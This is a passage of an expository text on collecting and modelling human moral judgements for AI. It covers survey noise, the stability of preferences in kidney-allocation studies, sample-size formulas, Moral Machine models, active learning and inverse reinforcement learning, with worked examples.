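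Real participants may also ask a chatbot to write their answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared answers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed with text from language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when describing social groups in response to sensitive questions. A builder could therefore lose much of the range of moral opinion without any single answer looking suspicious.

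### A procedure for checking a dataset

A builder can check a collection of moral data before training on it by taking these steps:

1. **Trace the origin.** Find out who supplied the records, when, and through which company or website. Answers that people gave before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are much less likely to come from a chatbot. For later answers, ask how the collector confirmed that each respondent was a real person and took part only once.

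2. **Write down the incentives.** Note what people gained or lost by each answer or act, and who could see them. A fixed payment per survey rewards speed, while an audience rewards looking good. For acts, also record the available options, their cost and what had happened just before.

3. **Estimate the carelessness.** Include a few two-option questions with an answer that nearly everyone accepts. Random clickers choose the odd answer about half the time, so if 4% of respondents choose it, up to about 8% may be clicking at random.

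4. **Compare a sample with behaviour.** Pick some respondents at random and, a few weeks later, give them a real choice with small stakes, such as whether to return an overpayment. Vary at least one feature, such as the amount, in both the questions and the real choices. Then compare the overall rates, each person's answer with that person's act, and the effect of the feature on each.

5. **Limit the use to what the comparison supports.** If people act less often than they say but the amount of money has the same effect on both, the builder can lower the model's overall rate and keep its weights. If the amount changes their answers but not their acts, the weights describe judgements only, and the builder should not use them to predict conduct.

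## Telling noise from a change of mind

In one questionnaire about kidney transplants, patient A has no children, does not drink and has no criminal record, but is obese. Patient B has a normal weight and three children to support, but has one drink a day and two convictions for violent crime. Suppose a volunteer gives the kidney to B on Monday and to A on Thursday. A builder who asked only on Monday would record a preference for B and have no reason to doubt it.

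A single answer looks the same whether it comes from a settled view, a slight leaning or a guess. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind developers use to train language models. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. One person rated this exchange on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

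The researchers collected 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. Four cases looked like measurement failures, such as careless reading, and one looked like a genuine view that was still forming. These proportions depend on the researchers' own reading of the cases and describe only inconsistent ratings. The researchers could sort the cases only because each person had rated the material more than once.

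### The same kidney questions, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two experiments had 52 participants. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy pairs among these six, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Across both experiments, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time.

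Accidental clicks explain little of this inconsistency. Participants saw a window for confirming each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it well either, because people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice (for one controversial pair, 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for their usual answer). People were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

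### A larger study

Much of the same team then ran a study with more people, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They invited participants to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Of the 1,410 people who began, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results come from these 404, who may be more patient and careful than the people who left.

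Each patient had eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, drinks per day, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. A session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' left and right positions so people would be less likely to recognise a comparison. In two of the six, seven features favoured the same patient. In another two, two features favoured each patient, as with A and B above, and in the last two, four features favoured each.

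The response stability of person i on comparison S is

RS(S; i) = (number of times i chose their usual patient in S) / (number of times i saw S)

The usual patient is the one the person chose at least half the time, so the score runs from 0.5 to 1. Someone who saw a comparison six times and chose A five times scores 5/6, or 0.83. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and least often on the lopsided ones.

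These figures probably understate how much people waver. A person who decided all six times by tossing a coin would score about 0.66 on average, not 0.5, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance.

Stability was lower on comparisons that a person found difficult. Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty by fitting a weighted sum of the features to each person's other choices and checking how close the two patients' scores were. They estimate that stability is about 13 percentage points lower when the weights predict a tie than when they predict one patient with 95% probability. They conclude that instability is more than random noise, since it varies with how people deliberate. But a person with fixed values and a little random error would also change their answer more often when the patients have nearly equal scores, so the link with difficulty does not show that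 anyone's values changed.

The second measure, model stability, is meant to detect changes in how people decide. The researchers trained a separate model on each session's 60 answers. They then tested two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated how much more often the models picked the same patient than they would by chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

Two models of a person can disagree even if the person's values stayed the same, because each learned from only 60 answers and some of those were errors. Boerstler and colleagues tried to allow for this by simulating respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models trained on different sessions from the same simulated respondent agreed 89% of the time, against 80% for real people. That comparison allows for the small number of answers, but not for errors, which the simulated respondents never made.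 In the larger study, models agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions. This is better evidence of real change, because random error would not grow with time, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure. This gave 147 people with stable answers and stable models, 153 with neither stable, and about 50 in each of the two mixed groups. They then trained programs to predict choices left out of the training data. With a separate program for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. When one language model learned from everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. For the unstable group, programs trained on one session also made more errors as people answered further questions, in three of the four sessions tested.

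### The ceiling that noise sets

Part of that difference in errors would exist even if the programs had learned everyone's values equally well. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 85% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right 85% of the time. No model can predict individual answers more accurately unless it can also predict when the person will answer differently. For a person who gives their usual answer only 70% of the time, the limit is 70%.

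Two answers from the first person agree if both are usual or both are unusual:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5%

A builder can reduce the noise by asking three times and recording the majority. The majority is the usual answer if at least two of the three answers are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 94%

With five answers, the figure rises to about 97%.

Researchers sometimes compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 American adults a general social survey twice, two weeks apart, and people matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A language model that had read a long interview with each person and their answers to other questions predicted 72.8% of the answers correctly. Another model, which had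 also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, predicted 75.2%. The highest accuracy a model could reach is probably above 79.5%, because a person's two answers can disagree when either one is unusual, while a model that always predicts the usual answer is wrong only when the one answer it is predicting is unusual. In the kidney example, the two answers agree 74.5% of the time and the model can reach 85%.

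These calculations assume that each answer has the same 85% chance of being the person's usual one, whatever they answered before. The assumption fails if the person remembers an earlier answer and repeats it, or if a mood lasts all morning. If a bad mood on 15% of days makes the volunteer give the unusual answer throughout a session, the majority of three answers from one session is right only 85% of the time. A builder should therefore spread the repeats over several days.

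Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, cite experiments on choices between gambles in which independence failed in this way. People reversed fewer preferences between sessions close together than between sessions further apart. It isn't safe to assume that independence holds for moral choices either.

The 85% may also be an average over very different people. If half of the participants always give their usual answer and the other half give it 70% of the time, the average is still 85%, but the majority of three answers matches the usual one only 89% of the time. In the experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%.

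### Separating error from change

Birnbaum and Wan's method for gambles could also help with moral questions. Researchers ask each question twice in the same session and again in later sessions. They assume that a person's true preference stays the same during one short session, so any difference between the two answers in a session must be an error.

Suppose that a volunteer's two answers within a session disagree 18% of the time. If each answer has a probability e of being an error, they disagree when exactly one of them is:

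2e(1 − e) = 0.18, so e = 0.1

If the volunteer's views never changed, an answer from this week and one from next week would also disagree 18% of the time. Suppose they disagree 26% of the time instead. On questions where the view has changed, the two answers disagree unless exactly one is an error, which is 82% of the time. If c is the share of questions on which the view changed, then

0.18(1 − c) + 0.82c = 0.26, so c = 0.125

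The volunteer has changed their view on about one question in eight, and the other disagreements are errors. Keswani and colleagues asked their repeated questions twice in every session, so their data would allow this kind of calculation. However, their response stability score combines both kinds of disagreement.

A builder can also check whether a change lasts. When a person answers the same question three times and one answer differs from the other two, random error is equally likely to have put the odd answer first, second or third. A lasting change of view puts it first or last. One person's three answers can't show which happened, but if the odd answer came first or last in clearly more than two-thirds of such cases across many people, that would show that some of them had changed their minds.

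In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) looked for lasting changes in judgements about sacrificing one person to save five. They gave 288 people six such dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and 241 of them answered a third time a week later. From the first round to the second, 14% of the judgements switched between "should" and "should not". The odds of a reversal in the third round were about five times as high for people who had already reversed a judgement as for those who had not.

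Only 16% of the participants reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most of the reversals were probably not reasoned, although they note that people often describe their own thinking inaccurately. A person who goes back and forth may also be thinking hard about a finely balanced case.

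Over longer periods, too, many changes seem to be temporary. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used 183 questions from an American survey to test whether people keep updating their views as they learn, or hold dispositions settled early in life and return to them after short-lived departures. On the whole, the answers fitted settled dispositions better.

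### Which view to follow

Even if a builder could perfectly separate error from change, a moral question would remain, because a real change may not deserve any weight. Suppose that Ruth and Omar make identical choices in every session. Both consider six features in the first session, but by the fifth they look only at the years of life each patient would gain. Ruth is tired and has stopped reading the other lines, while Omar has decided after some thought that a patient's drinking and weight should not count. The builder should probably follow Ruth's earlier answers and Omar's later ones, but can't tell from their choices which person is which.

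The method for gambles does not help here. If Ruth is tired for the whole of the fifth session, her two answers to each question will agree with each other and differ from her earlier ones, so the calculation will count her tiredness as a change in her true preferences.

The participants in the kidney study pose the same problem. Those who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been saving effort or working out what mattered to them. Those who gave unstable answers kept using many features, perhaps because they had not yet formed a view or because they thought a life-and-death choice should be considered afresh each time.

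Knowing why a person's view changed would not always settle which view to follow. Suppose a volunteer starts giving much more weight to waiting time after her brother joins the transplant list. She may have understood for the first time what years of dialysis are like, or she may be favouring people who resemble him. Deciding between these descriptions takes a moral judgement about what should influence her.

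Boerstler and colleagues suggest that someone who alternates between two patients may also be indifferent. Such a person consistently thinks that either patient may have the kidney. But if the person chose A slightly more often than B, a model that learned from those choices and always returned the more likely answer would give the kidney to A every time. The patients do care which of them gets it, and B could reasonably ask for a lottery.

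### What each remedy assumes

**Repeating the question** and taking the majority answer assumes that a person's usual answer is the one to copy. This works for a volunteer who is sometimes careless, but not for one who changes their mind after careful thought. If that volunteer answers A in the first three sessions and B in the last two, the majority answer is still A.

Repeating questions also takes up time that people could spend on new ones. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate when people are likely to have clear preferences, or when 80% to 90% stability is enough for the purpose. But close cases reveal the most about how someone trades one feature against another, so a builder cannot avoid the problem of unstable answers by asking only easy questions.

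Giving later answers more weight would favour the new view of the volunteer who changed from A to B. If each session counts twice as much as the one before, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and B wins 24 to 7. This assumes that later views are better. That works for Omar, but for Ruth it gives the most weight to the session in which she was most tired. It also works better for people who update their views than for people who drift away from a settled view and come back to it.

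**Asking for reasons** could distinguish Ruth from Omar directly, if they know why their answers changed and are willing to say so. In the larger kidney study, participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Many of those with the most stable answers had relied on only a few features but reported that more features mattered. People may be better at reporting simple facts, such as having stopped reading the line about drinking, than at estimating how much each feature influenced them.

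**Allowing time to reflect** assumes that reflection brings people closer to what they value. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, slower answers were no more stable. Average stability was 92% for answers that took at least nine seconds and 93% for all answers. But people chose their own pace and may have slowed down for the hardest cases, so this does not show what would happen if a builder gave everyone a day to think.

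Removing inconsistent people takes less work than any of these, but it can change the values in the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful requests to a language model were. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Filtering would therefore make the trained model stricter, but the researchers leave open whether it would make the model better. Some raters may have been consistent only because they gave nearly everything a high score.

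A builder could combine several of these remedies by showing people their conflicting answers on a later day and asking which one they stand by and why. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such conflicts to people who deliberate from scratch each time. This approach assumes that people will reconsider the conflict instead of choosing whichever answer makes them look consistent.

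## Working out how many examples are needed

Even when the answers are reliable, a builder cannot realistically collect a verdict on every possible case and look up the one needed. In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues described each patient with eight features. If each feature had only five levels, there would be 5⁸ = 390,625 possible patients and about 76 billion pairs. Someone who compared a pair every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 24,000 years to finish.

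A program therefore has to infer almost all of its verdicts from answers about other cases. Suppose a volunteer chose a patient with two children over one with none. The builder can apply that answer to a patient with three children only by making an assumption, such as that more children always strengthen a patient's claim. Every model relies on such assumptions, and the number of examples it needs depends on how strong they are.

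### Assumptions in place of data

Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, apply a mathematical result known as the no-free-lunch theorem to moral learning. If every possible way of matching verdicts to cases is equally likely to be correct, no learning method does better on average than any other on cases it has not seen. A builder can expect few errors only by limiting the candidate rules in advance. For a limited set, they give a standard formula for the number of examples, m, that is enough:

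m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| − ln δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the highest error rate the builder will accept, and δ is the risk of exceeding that rate because of an unlucky sample.

Suppose the builder assumes that people add up eight weighted features, and that each weight has one of ten values. There are then 10⁸ candidate rules. For an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% probability, the formula gives

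(1/0.05)(18.4 + 3.0) ≈ 430 examples

If the builder also allows a weight for each of the 28 pairs of features, the number of examples needed rises to about 1,720. If the builder assumes nothing, so that each of the 76 billion pairs of patients could have either verdict, whatever the verdicts on the others, the formula gives about a trillion examples, which is more than the number of pairs.

These figures are better for comparing models than for deciding how many examples to collect. Shaw and colleagues note that far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the formula also assumes that the answers contain no errors and that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. The weighted sum needs the fewest examples, but some people choose by rules that no weighted sum can match, and for them some errors would remain no matter how many examples were collected.

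Strong assumptions therefore reduce the amount of data needed, but they cause permanent errors when they are wrong. Shaw and colleagues trained two programs on the same artificial data. Both classified every training example correctly, but the program whose assumptions matched how the data was generated made far fewer mistakes on new cases. They warn that finding a suitable model and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

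The formula also treats the verdicts as coming from one source. *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2019) adapts this kind of analysis to cases where several people judge individual examples and the builder wants to combine their judgements into one general policy.

### Fifteen million decisions

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared strong and weak assumptions using 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine website. In each, an empty self-driving car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

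Their simple model was a weighted sum with 22 numbers: a value for each of the 20 character types, a penalty for a group that the car could save only by swerving, and a penalty for crossing illegally. The alternative was a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers. It used the same facts about each dilemma but could combine them in any way, and could assign a girl a different value depending on whether she was on the left or the right. The researchers trained both models on samples of different sizes and tested them on decisions held back from training.

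With small samples, the simple model predicted well and the network badly. The simple model hardly improved as the data grew, while the network kept improving and eventually overtook it. In a preliminary study of 12.5 million decisions, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, found that the network was ahead once it had more than about 100,000 decisions, and that it improved little after that. These were the results of the main study:

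| Method of prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Character values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a rough ceiling because visitors disagreed with each other. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because the researchers calculated this figure from the same answers it predicts.

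The network outperformed the simple 22-number model by only 1.2 percentage points, but the simple model's extra errors were concentrated in certain dilemmas. In one, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally in front of the car, and a cat was crossing legally in the other lane. About 78% of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41% because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference between the values it gave the woman and the cat.

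Agrawal and colleagues used such gaps to find out what the simple model lacked. They added a rule favouring humans over animals, another favouring the young over the old, and rules for four other contrasts that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas. These rules raised the simple model's accuracy to 76.0%. After three more rounds of additions it matched the network, and people could still read every weight.

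The researchers compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers, because the largest gaps between the model and the raw answers often came from errors in the data. According to the records, 99.4% of 649 visitors chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of visitors killed the humans. The network, which had learned from all the similar dilemmas, predicted that 17% would do so in this one. The researchers treat the 99.4% figure as noise, but chance could hardly produce it with 649 independent answers, so the records are probably wrong.

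The later rounds revealed factors that few builders would have listed in advance. Visitors often didn't apply their preference for humans over animals to criminals. They were also lenient towards children who crossed illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. The researchers tested both findings on new participants. People saved a criminal instead of a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans, and three of the four differences the researchers had predicted for children appeared. A builder who discovers that people value criminals less can decide whether a machine should copy this, which is harder if the preference is hidden inside a network.

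When the researchers gave the network the six contrasts as extra inputs, its performance improved with small samples but not with large ones. Knowing which factors matter can therefore replace a lot of data. The 100,000-decision figure is also specific to these dilemmas, and someone building a model with more features or less orderly questions might need many more.

### Learning about one person from others

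Nobody will answer 100,000 questions, so a builder who wants to model one person's values has to work from a few dozen answers at most. A hierarchical model helps by assuming that members of a group have similar but not identical values. It estimates the group's average and how much its members differ, then combines both with each person's answers to estimate that person's values.

A simplified version works like this. Suppose a group spares the younger person in 75% of its choices, and one member, Maya, has done so in all eight of hers. Her answers alone suggest 100%, but eight answers are weak evidence. If the model gives the group's average as much weight as 12 answers, its estimate for Maya is

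(8 + 12 × 0.75) / (8 + 12) = 85%

If she had answered 48 questions and always spared the younger person, the estimate would be 95%. The number 12 comes from fitting the model to the data, and it would be larger if the group's members were more alike.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) built such a model for the Moral Machine. It described the characters by 18 features, such as being old or being a doctor, and gave each respondent their own weights for those features. The model also learned which weights are correlated. Someone who values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

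The model was trained on each person's first eight answers and tested on the next five, using groups of 4 to 128 people. Its predictions improved steadily as the group grew, although each person still supplied only eight training answers. A version that gave each person separate weights but ignored the group did not improve, because nobody's answers affected its estimates for anyone else. Even the largest group supplied only 1,024 training answers.

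The hierarchical model assumes that each weight follows a bell curve across the group. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated participants whose values followed lopsided distributions instead. A neural network trained on 2,000 of them predicted new participants' choices better than the hierarchical model, even though the researchers had given that model the group's true average and spread. In every test, however, the hierarchical model beat separate estimates for each person, so an imperfect assumption about the group was better than none. The network learned only what the group had in common, and training it further on a person's own eight answers made no significant difference.

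Borrowing from the group also has a moral drawback. If Maya has thought hard about age and disagrees with her neighbours about it, the model treats part of her view as noise until she has answered many more questions.

### Counting independent answers

Sometimes a builder needs only one number. Suppose the bus company wants to estimate the share of passengers who approve of waiting for a latecomer, to within 3 percentage points and with 95% confidence. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a sufficient number of answers:

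n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.03²) = 3.689 / 0.0018 ≈ 2,050

In this formula, ε is the margin of error and δ is the risk that the estimate falls outside it. The usual survey formula, which relies on a bell-curve approximation, gives about 1,070 answers. Hoeffding's figure is higher because it holds for any true share and any distribution of results. With either formula, reducing the margin from 3 points to 1 requires nine times as many answers.

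The number of answers needed for each question grows slowly as the company adds questions. If it asks 100 questions and wants all 100 results to be within 3 points, with 95% confidence in the whole set, it can divide the 0.05 risk of error by 100. The formula then gives about 4,600 answers to each question, a little over twice as many as for a single question.

These calculations require independent answers from people chosen at random. Most moral datasets contain many answers from each person, and one person's answers resemble each other. Suppose 400 people each compare 60 pairs of kidney patients, roughly as in one session of the study by Keswani and colleagues, and the builder wants to know how often the public favours the patient with more dependents. Some people nearly always favour that patient, so their sixtieth answer adds little to the first 59.

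Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-person correlation, which is 0 if a person's answers are no more alike than those of strangers and 1 if they are all the same. Even a correlation of 0.1 greatly reduces the value of the 24,000 answers:

24,000 / (1 + (60 − 1) × 0.1) = 24,000 / 6.9 ≈ 3,500

The dataset's 24,000 answers are worth about 3,500 independent ones, so the usual margin of error is about 1.7 points instead of 0.6. At this correlation, one person's answers can never be worth more than ten independent ones, however many questions they answer. If 2,400 people answered ten questions each, the dataset would be the same size but worth about 12,600 independent answers.

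A builder who wants to know what the public thinks should usually recruit more people and ask each of them fewer questions. But estimating one person's weights takes many answers from that person.

### Choosing the next question

Active learning reduces the number of questions needed by using earlier answers to choose each new question. Suppose a builder wants to know how many extra years of life would outweigh having one dependent for a volunteer, and the answer is between 0 and 16. The builder first asks the volunteer to choose between a patient who would gain eight more years and one who has a dependent. If the volunteer chooses the extra years, the answer is below eight, and the builder next asks about four. Each question halves the range, so four questions find the answer to within a year.

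Now suppose the true answer is five, but the volunteer mistakenly chooses the dependent on the first question. The program rules out eight and below, then asks about 12, 10 and 9 years. The volunteer answers all three correctly, so the program's estimate ends up between eight and nine. None of these later questions could reveal the mistake, whereas a random set would probably have included one about six or seven years. More careful methods allow for errors, but the most informative questions are often near ties, which people also answer least consistently.

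In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues argue that active learning depends on three assumptions that may fail for moral preferences: that people's preferences are stable, that the builder has chosen the right kind of model, and that answers contain little noise. They tested each assumption by simulating people who answered up to 50 questions, comparing random questions with two forms of active learning. One asked about the pair closest to a tie, and the other, a Bayesian method, asked the question expected to be most informative.

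While preferences stayed the same, both methods learned faster than random questioning. The researchers then changed the simulated people's values partway through, for example by making them consider only their most important feature. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questioning again within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit values the person no longer held.

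Active learning also helped little when the simulated people followed if-then rules but the program assumed a weighted sum. Noise mattered less if it affected only the final choice, and the Bayesian method was then ahead after as few as 20 questions. But if the weights varied from one question to the next, active learning helped only when the variation was small.

The people in these tests were simulated, with randomly chosen weights, so the results show how active learning can fail but not how often it fails with real volunteers. A builder could limit the damage by mixing in some random questions and repeating a few early ones. The random questions would also remain useful if the builder later switched models, since questions chosen to suit one model may suit another badly.

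### How people learn a rule from three examples

People learn many moral rules from far less evidence than these programs need, and usually without hearing a full statement of what is allowed. One explanation is the size principle. When several rules fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest kinds of case is the most probable, other things being equal.

Suppose a housemate objects on three occasions when you borrow something without asking, first a pan, then a knife, then a mug. The rule might cover four kinds of kitchen equipment, or 12 kinds of belongings including those four. If each example is picked at random from the kinds of things the rule covers, the probability that all three come from the kitchen is 1 under the narrow rule and (4/12)³ = 1/27 under the wide one. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. If you had thought the wide rule nine times as likely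 beforehand, the narrow rule would now be three times as likely as the wide one.

This depends on how the examples arose. Suppose instead that you happened to borrow three kitchen items and the housemate objected each time. Both rules predict those objections with certainty, so the examples don't favour either. Moral datasets have the same problem. If a forum's users mostly complain about flatmates, a program that applied the size principle to their complaints might infer that the rules against lying apply only at home.

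Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle, which psychologists already used to explain how people learn words, also explains some subtle moral distinctions, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. A rule against causing an outcome is narrower than a rule against both causing it and letting it happen, so a child who hears only about people who caused the outcome has reason to infer the narrower rule.

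In their experiments, a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer the narrower rule. The size principle gives only weak support after one example, so the participants must have started with some expectation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have noticed that most rules forbid acts rather than outcomes, and expect a new rule to do the same. Alternatively, people may be born with this expectation. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, treats statistical learning as one of several competing explanations of how people acquire norms, alongside simple association and innate moral faculties.

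Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle by varying how many people a rule might cover. They told 480 adults about an island where two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, lived together and about 35% of each wore ribbons. A video identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking it too.

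If the rule applied to everyone and the video showed offenders at random, all four would come from a group with 20% of the population less than once in 600 times. For a group with 80% of the population, it would happen about 40% of the time. Participants should therefore have inferred a rule for one group more often when that group was small, and they did:

| Share of the islanders in the offenders' group | Participants' judgements that fitted a rule for that group only |
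|---|---|
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 100% | 19% |

The effect was much weaker than the probabilities imply. Both adults and children inferred that a rule applied to everyone more often than an unbiased statistical learner would. In a second experiment with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless. The rules concerned hats and ribbons, so the experiments show how people learn the scope of an arbitrary rule, and the results may not apply to rules about serious harm.

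People who learn this quickly still depend on assumptions. A learner can use the size principle to choose between two rules after three examples only because they have already excluded thousands of others, such as a rule against borrowing things on Tuesdays.

### Language models without moral labels

A pretrained language model has also acquired expectations about morality from text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* reports how well four open models could label moral statements without any labels from people. The researchers used versions trained only to predict text. For example, a model had to mark the statement "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false.

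The method begins with random labels for a few statements. It then proposes labels for others and revises earlier ones, searching for a set in which the model can predict each label from the rest and no two labels contradict each other. On 2,024 statements from the collection of judgements used to train Delphi, the resulting labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. This was at least as good as training the models on human labels.

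The results varied more on ETHICS, a set of moral questions that people had sorted by type. One small model's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. The researchers also tested whether the models would answer that 213 social groups have various human rights. The method gave the wrong answer in 4.1% of cases, compared with about 12% when they simply asked the same models.

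The method works only when the model has already learned the concept well, so it may fail on a local custom that the training text rarely mentions. A coherent set of labels can also be wrong if the model has learned a consistent prejudice. The researchers could measure accuracy only because people had labelled the same statements, so a builder would also need some human labels.

### Rare and grave cases

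Suppose the driverless bus learns from records of people who ran to catch a bus, and one runner in 100,000 was fleeing an attacker. A million records would contain about ten such people. A model that had the bus drive off without them, as it would with any other late passenger, would still be right about the other 99.999% of runners. The formula Shaw and colleagues use allows this because it limits the average error over all cases, and all the errors could involve the people in danger.

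Collecting more records of the same kind raises the number of emergencies but not their share, so ordinary runners still make up most of the training data. The company would need about 205 million records to get 2,050 examples of people fleeing an attacker. Those examples would also vary, since some attackers are close behind and some are already on the bus, and each type would be even rarer.

The company could give the ten emergencies more weight in training, but it would still have only ten examples. It could also ask people what a driver should do for someone being chased, and collect 2,050 answers in a week. These would describe responses to an imagined emergency, and would cover only the dangers the company had thought to ask about. For other dangers, it could program the bus to stop and call a human controller whenever a situation looks unlike anything in its records, though the bus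 would have to distinguish a frightened passenger from a late one.

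## Inferring values from observed actions

A recording of someone sharing lunch with a hungry colleague shows what the person did. To act in situations nobody recorded, a machine also needs an estimate of how much the person valued sharing. Inverse reinforcement learning produces this estimate by searching for a reward function that would lead to the recorded behaviour. The search depends on an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions, and the recordings cannot confirm that assumption.

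### From actions to a reward

Joan eats lunch at work with a colleague who sometimes forgets to bring food. To learn from her, a builder first lists the states, or situations she can be in, such as sitting with a colleague who has food or one who has none. The builder then lists the actions open to her in each state. When the colleague has no food, she can share her lunch or keep it. The demonstrations are recordings of 100 such days, and Joan shared on 73 of them.

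The builder also needs a rule that connects rewards to actions. In the usual rule, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value times a rationality parameter, β:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

Q(a), the value of action a, is its immediate reward plus the later rewards the person expects from it. The sum runs over every available action b. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the person picks the most valuable action more reliably. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model that builders use for choices between patients.

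The builder now tries a candidate reward. Suppose keeping the lunch is worth 0, sharing it is also worth 0, and β is 1. The rule predicts that Joan will share half the time, which is 23 percentage points too low, so the program raises the reward for sharing. It multiplies the gap by a step size, here 4, adds the result to the reward, and predicts again:

| Round | Reward for sharing | Predicted sharing | Gap from 73% |
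|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.0 points |
| 2 | 0.92 | 71.5% | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 0.98 | 72.7% | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 0.99 | 72.9% | 0.1 points |

The reward settles at ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

Longer tasks need more computation, because the value of an action depends on what happens afterwards. For each candidate reward, the program has to predict how someone with that reward would behave over the whole task. It then compares how often the predicted and recorded behaviour reach each state, and adjusts the reward to reduce the differences.

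Economists separately developed almost the same method. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and finds that they share the exponential rule but interpret it differently. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, partly for reasons an observer cannot see. For example, Joan may have kept her lunch on those 27 days because she had missed breakfast. Computer scientists usually treat the variation as randomness in the choice itself. The interpretation matters for a machine meant to adopt Joan's values, because it should respect a missed breakfast as a reason but should not copy a lapse.

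The method can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Route planner designers can safely assume that most travellers want to reach their destination and are fairly good at getting there.

### One rate of sharing, three explanations

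The calculation for Joan assumed a rationality of 1. The rule uses only the product of rationality and reward, so other combinations fit her behaviour equally well:

| Reward for sharing | Rationality | Product | Predicted sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 73% |

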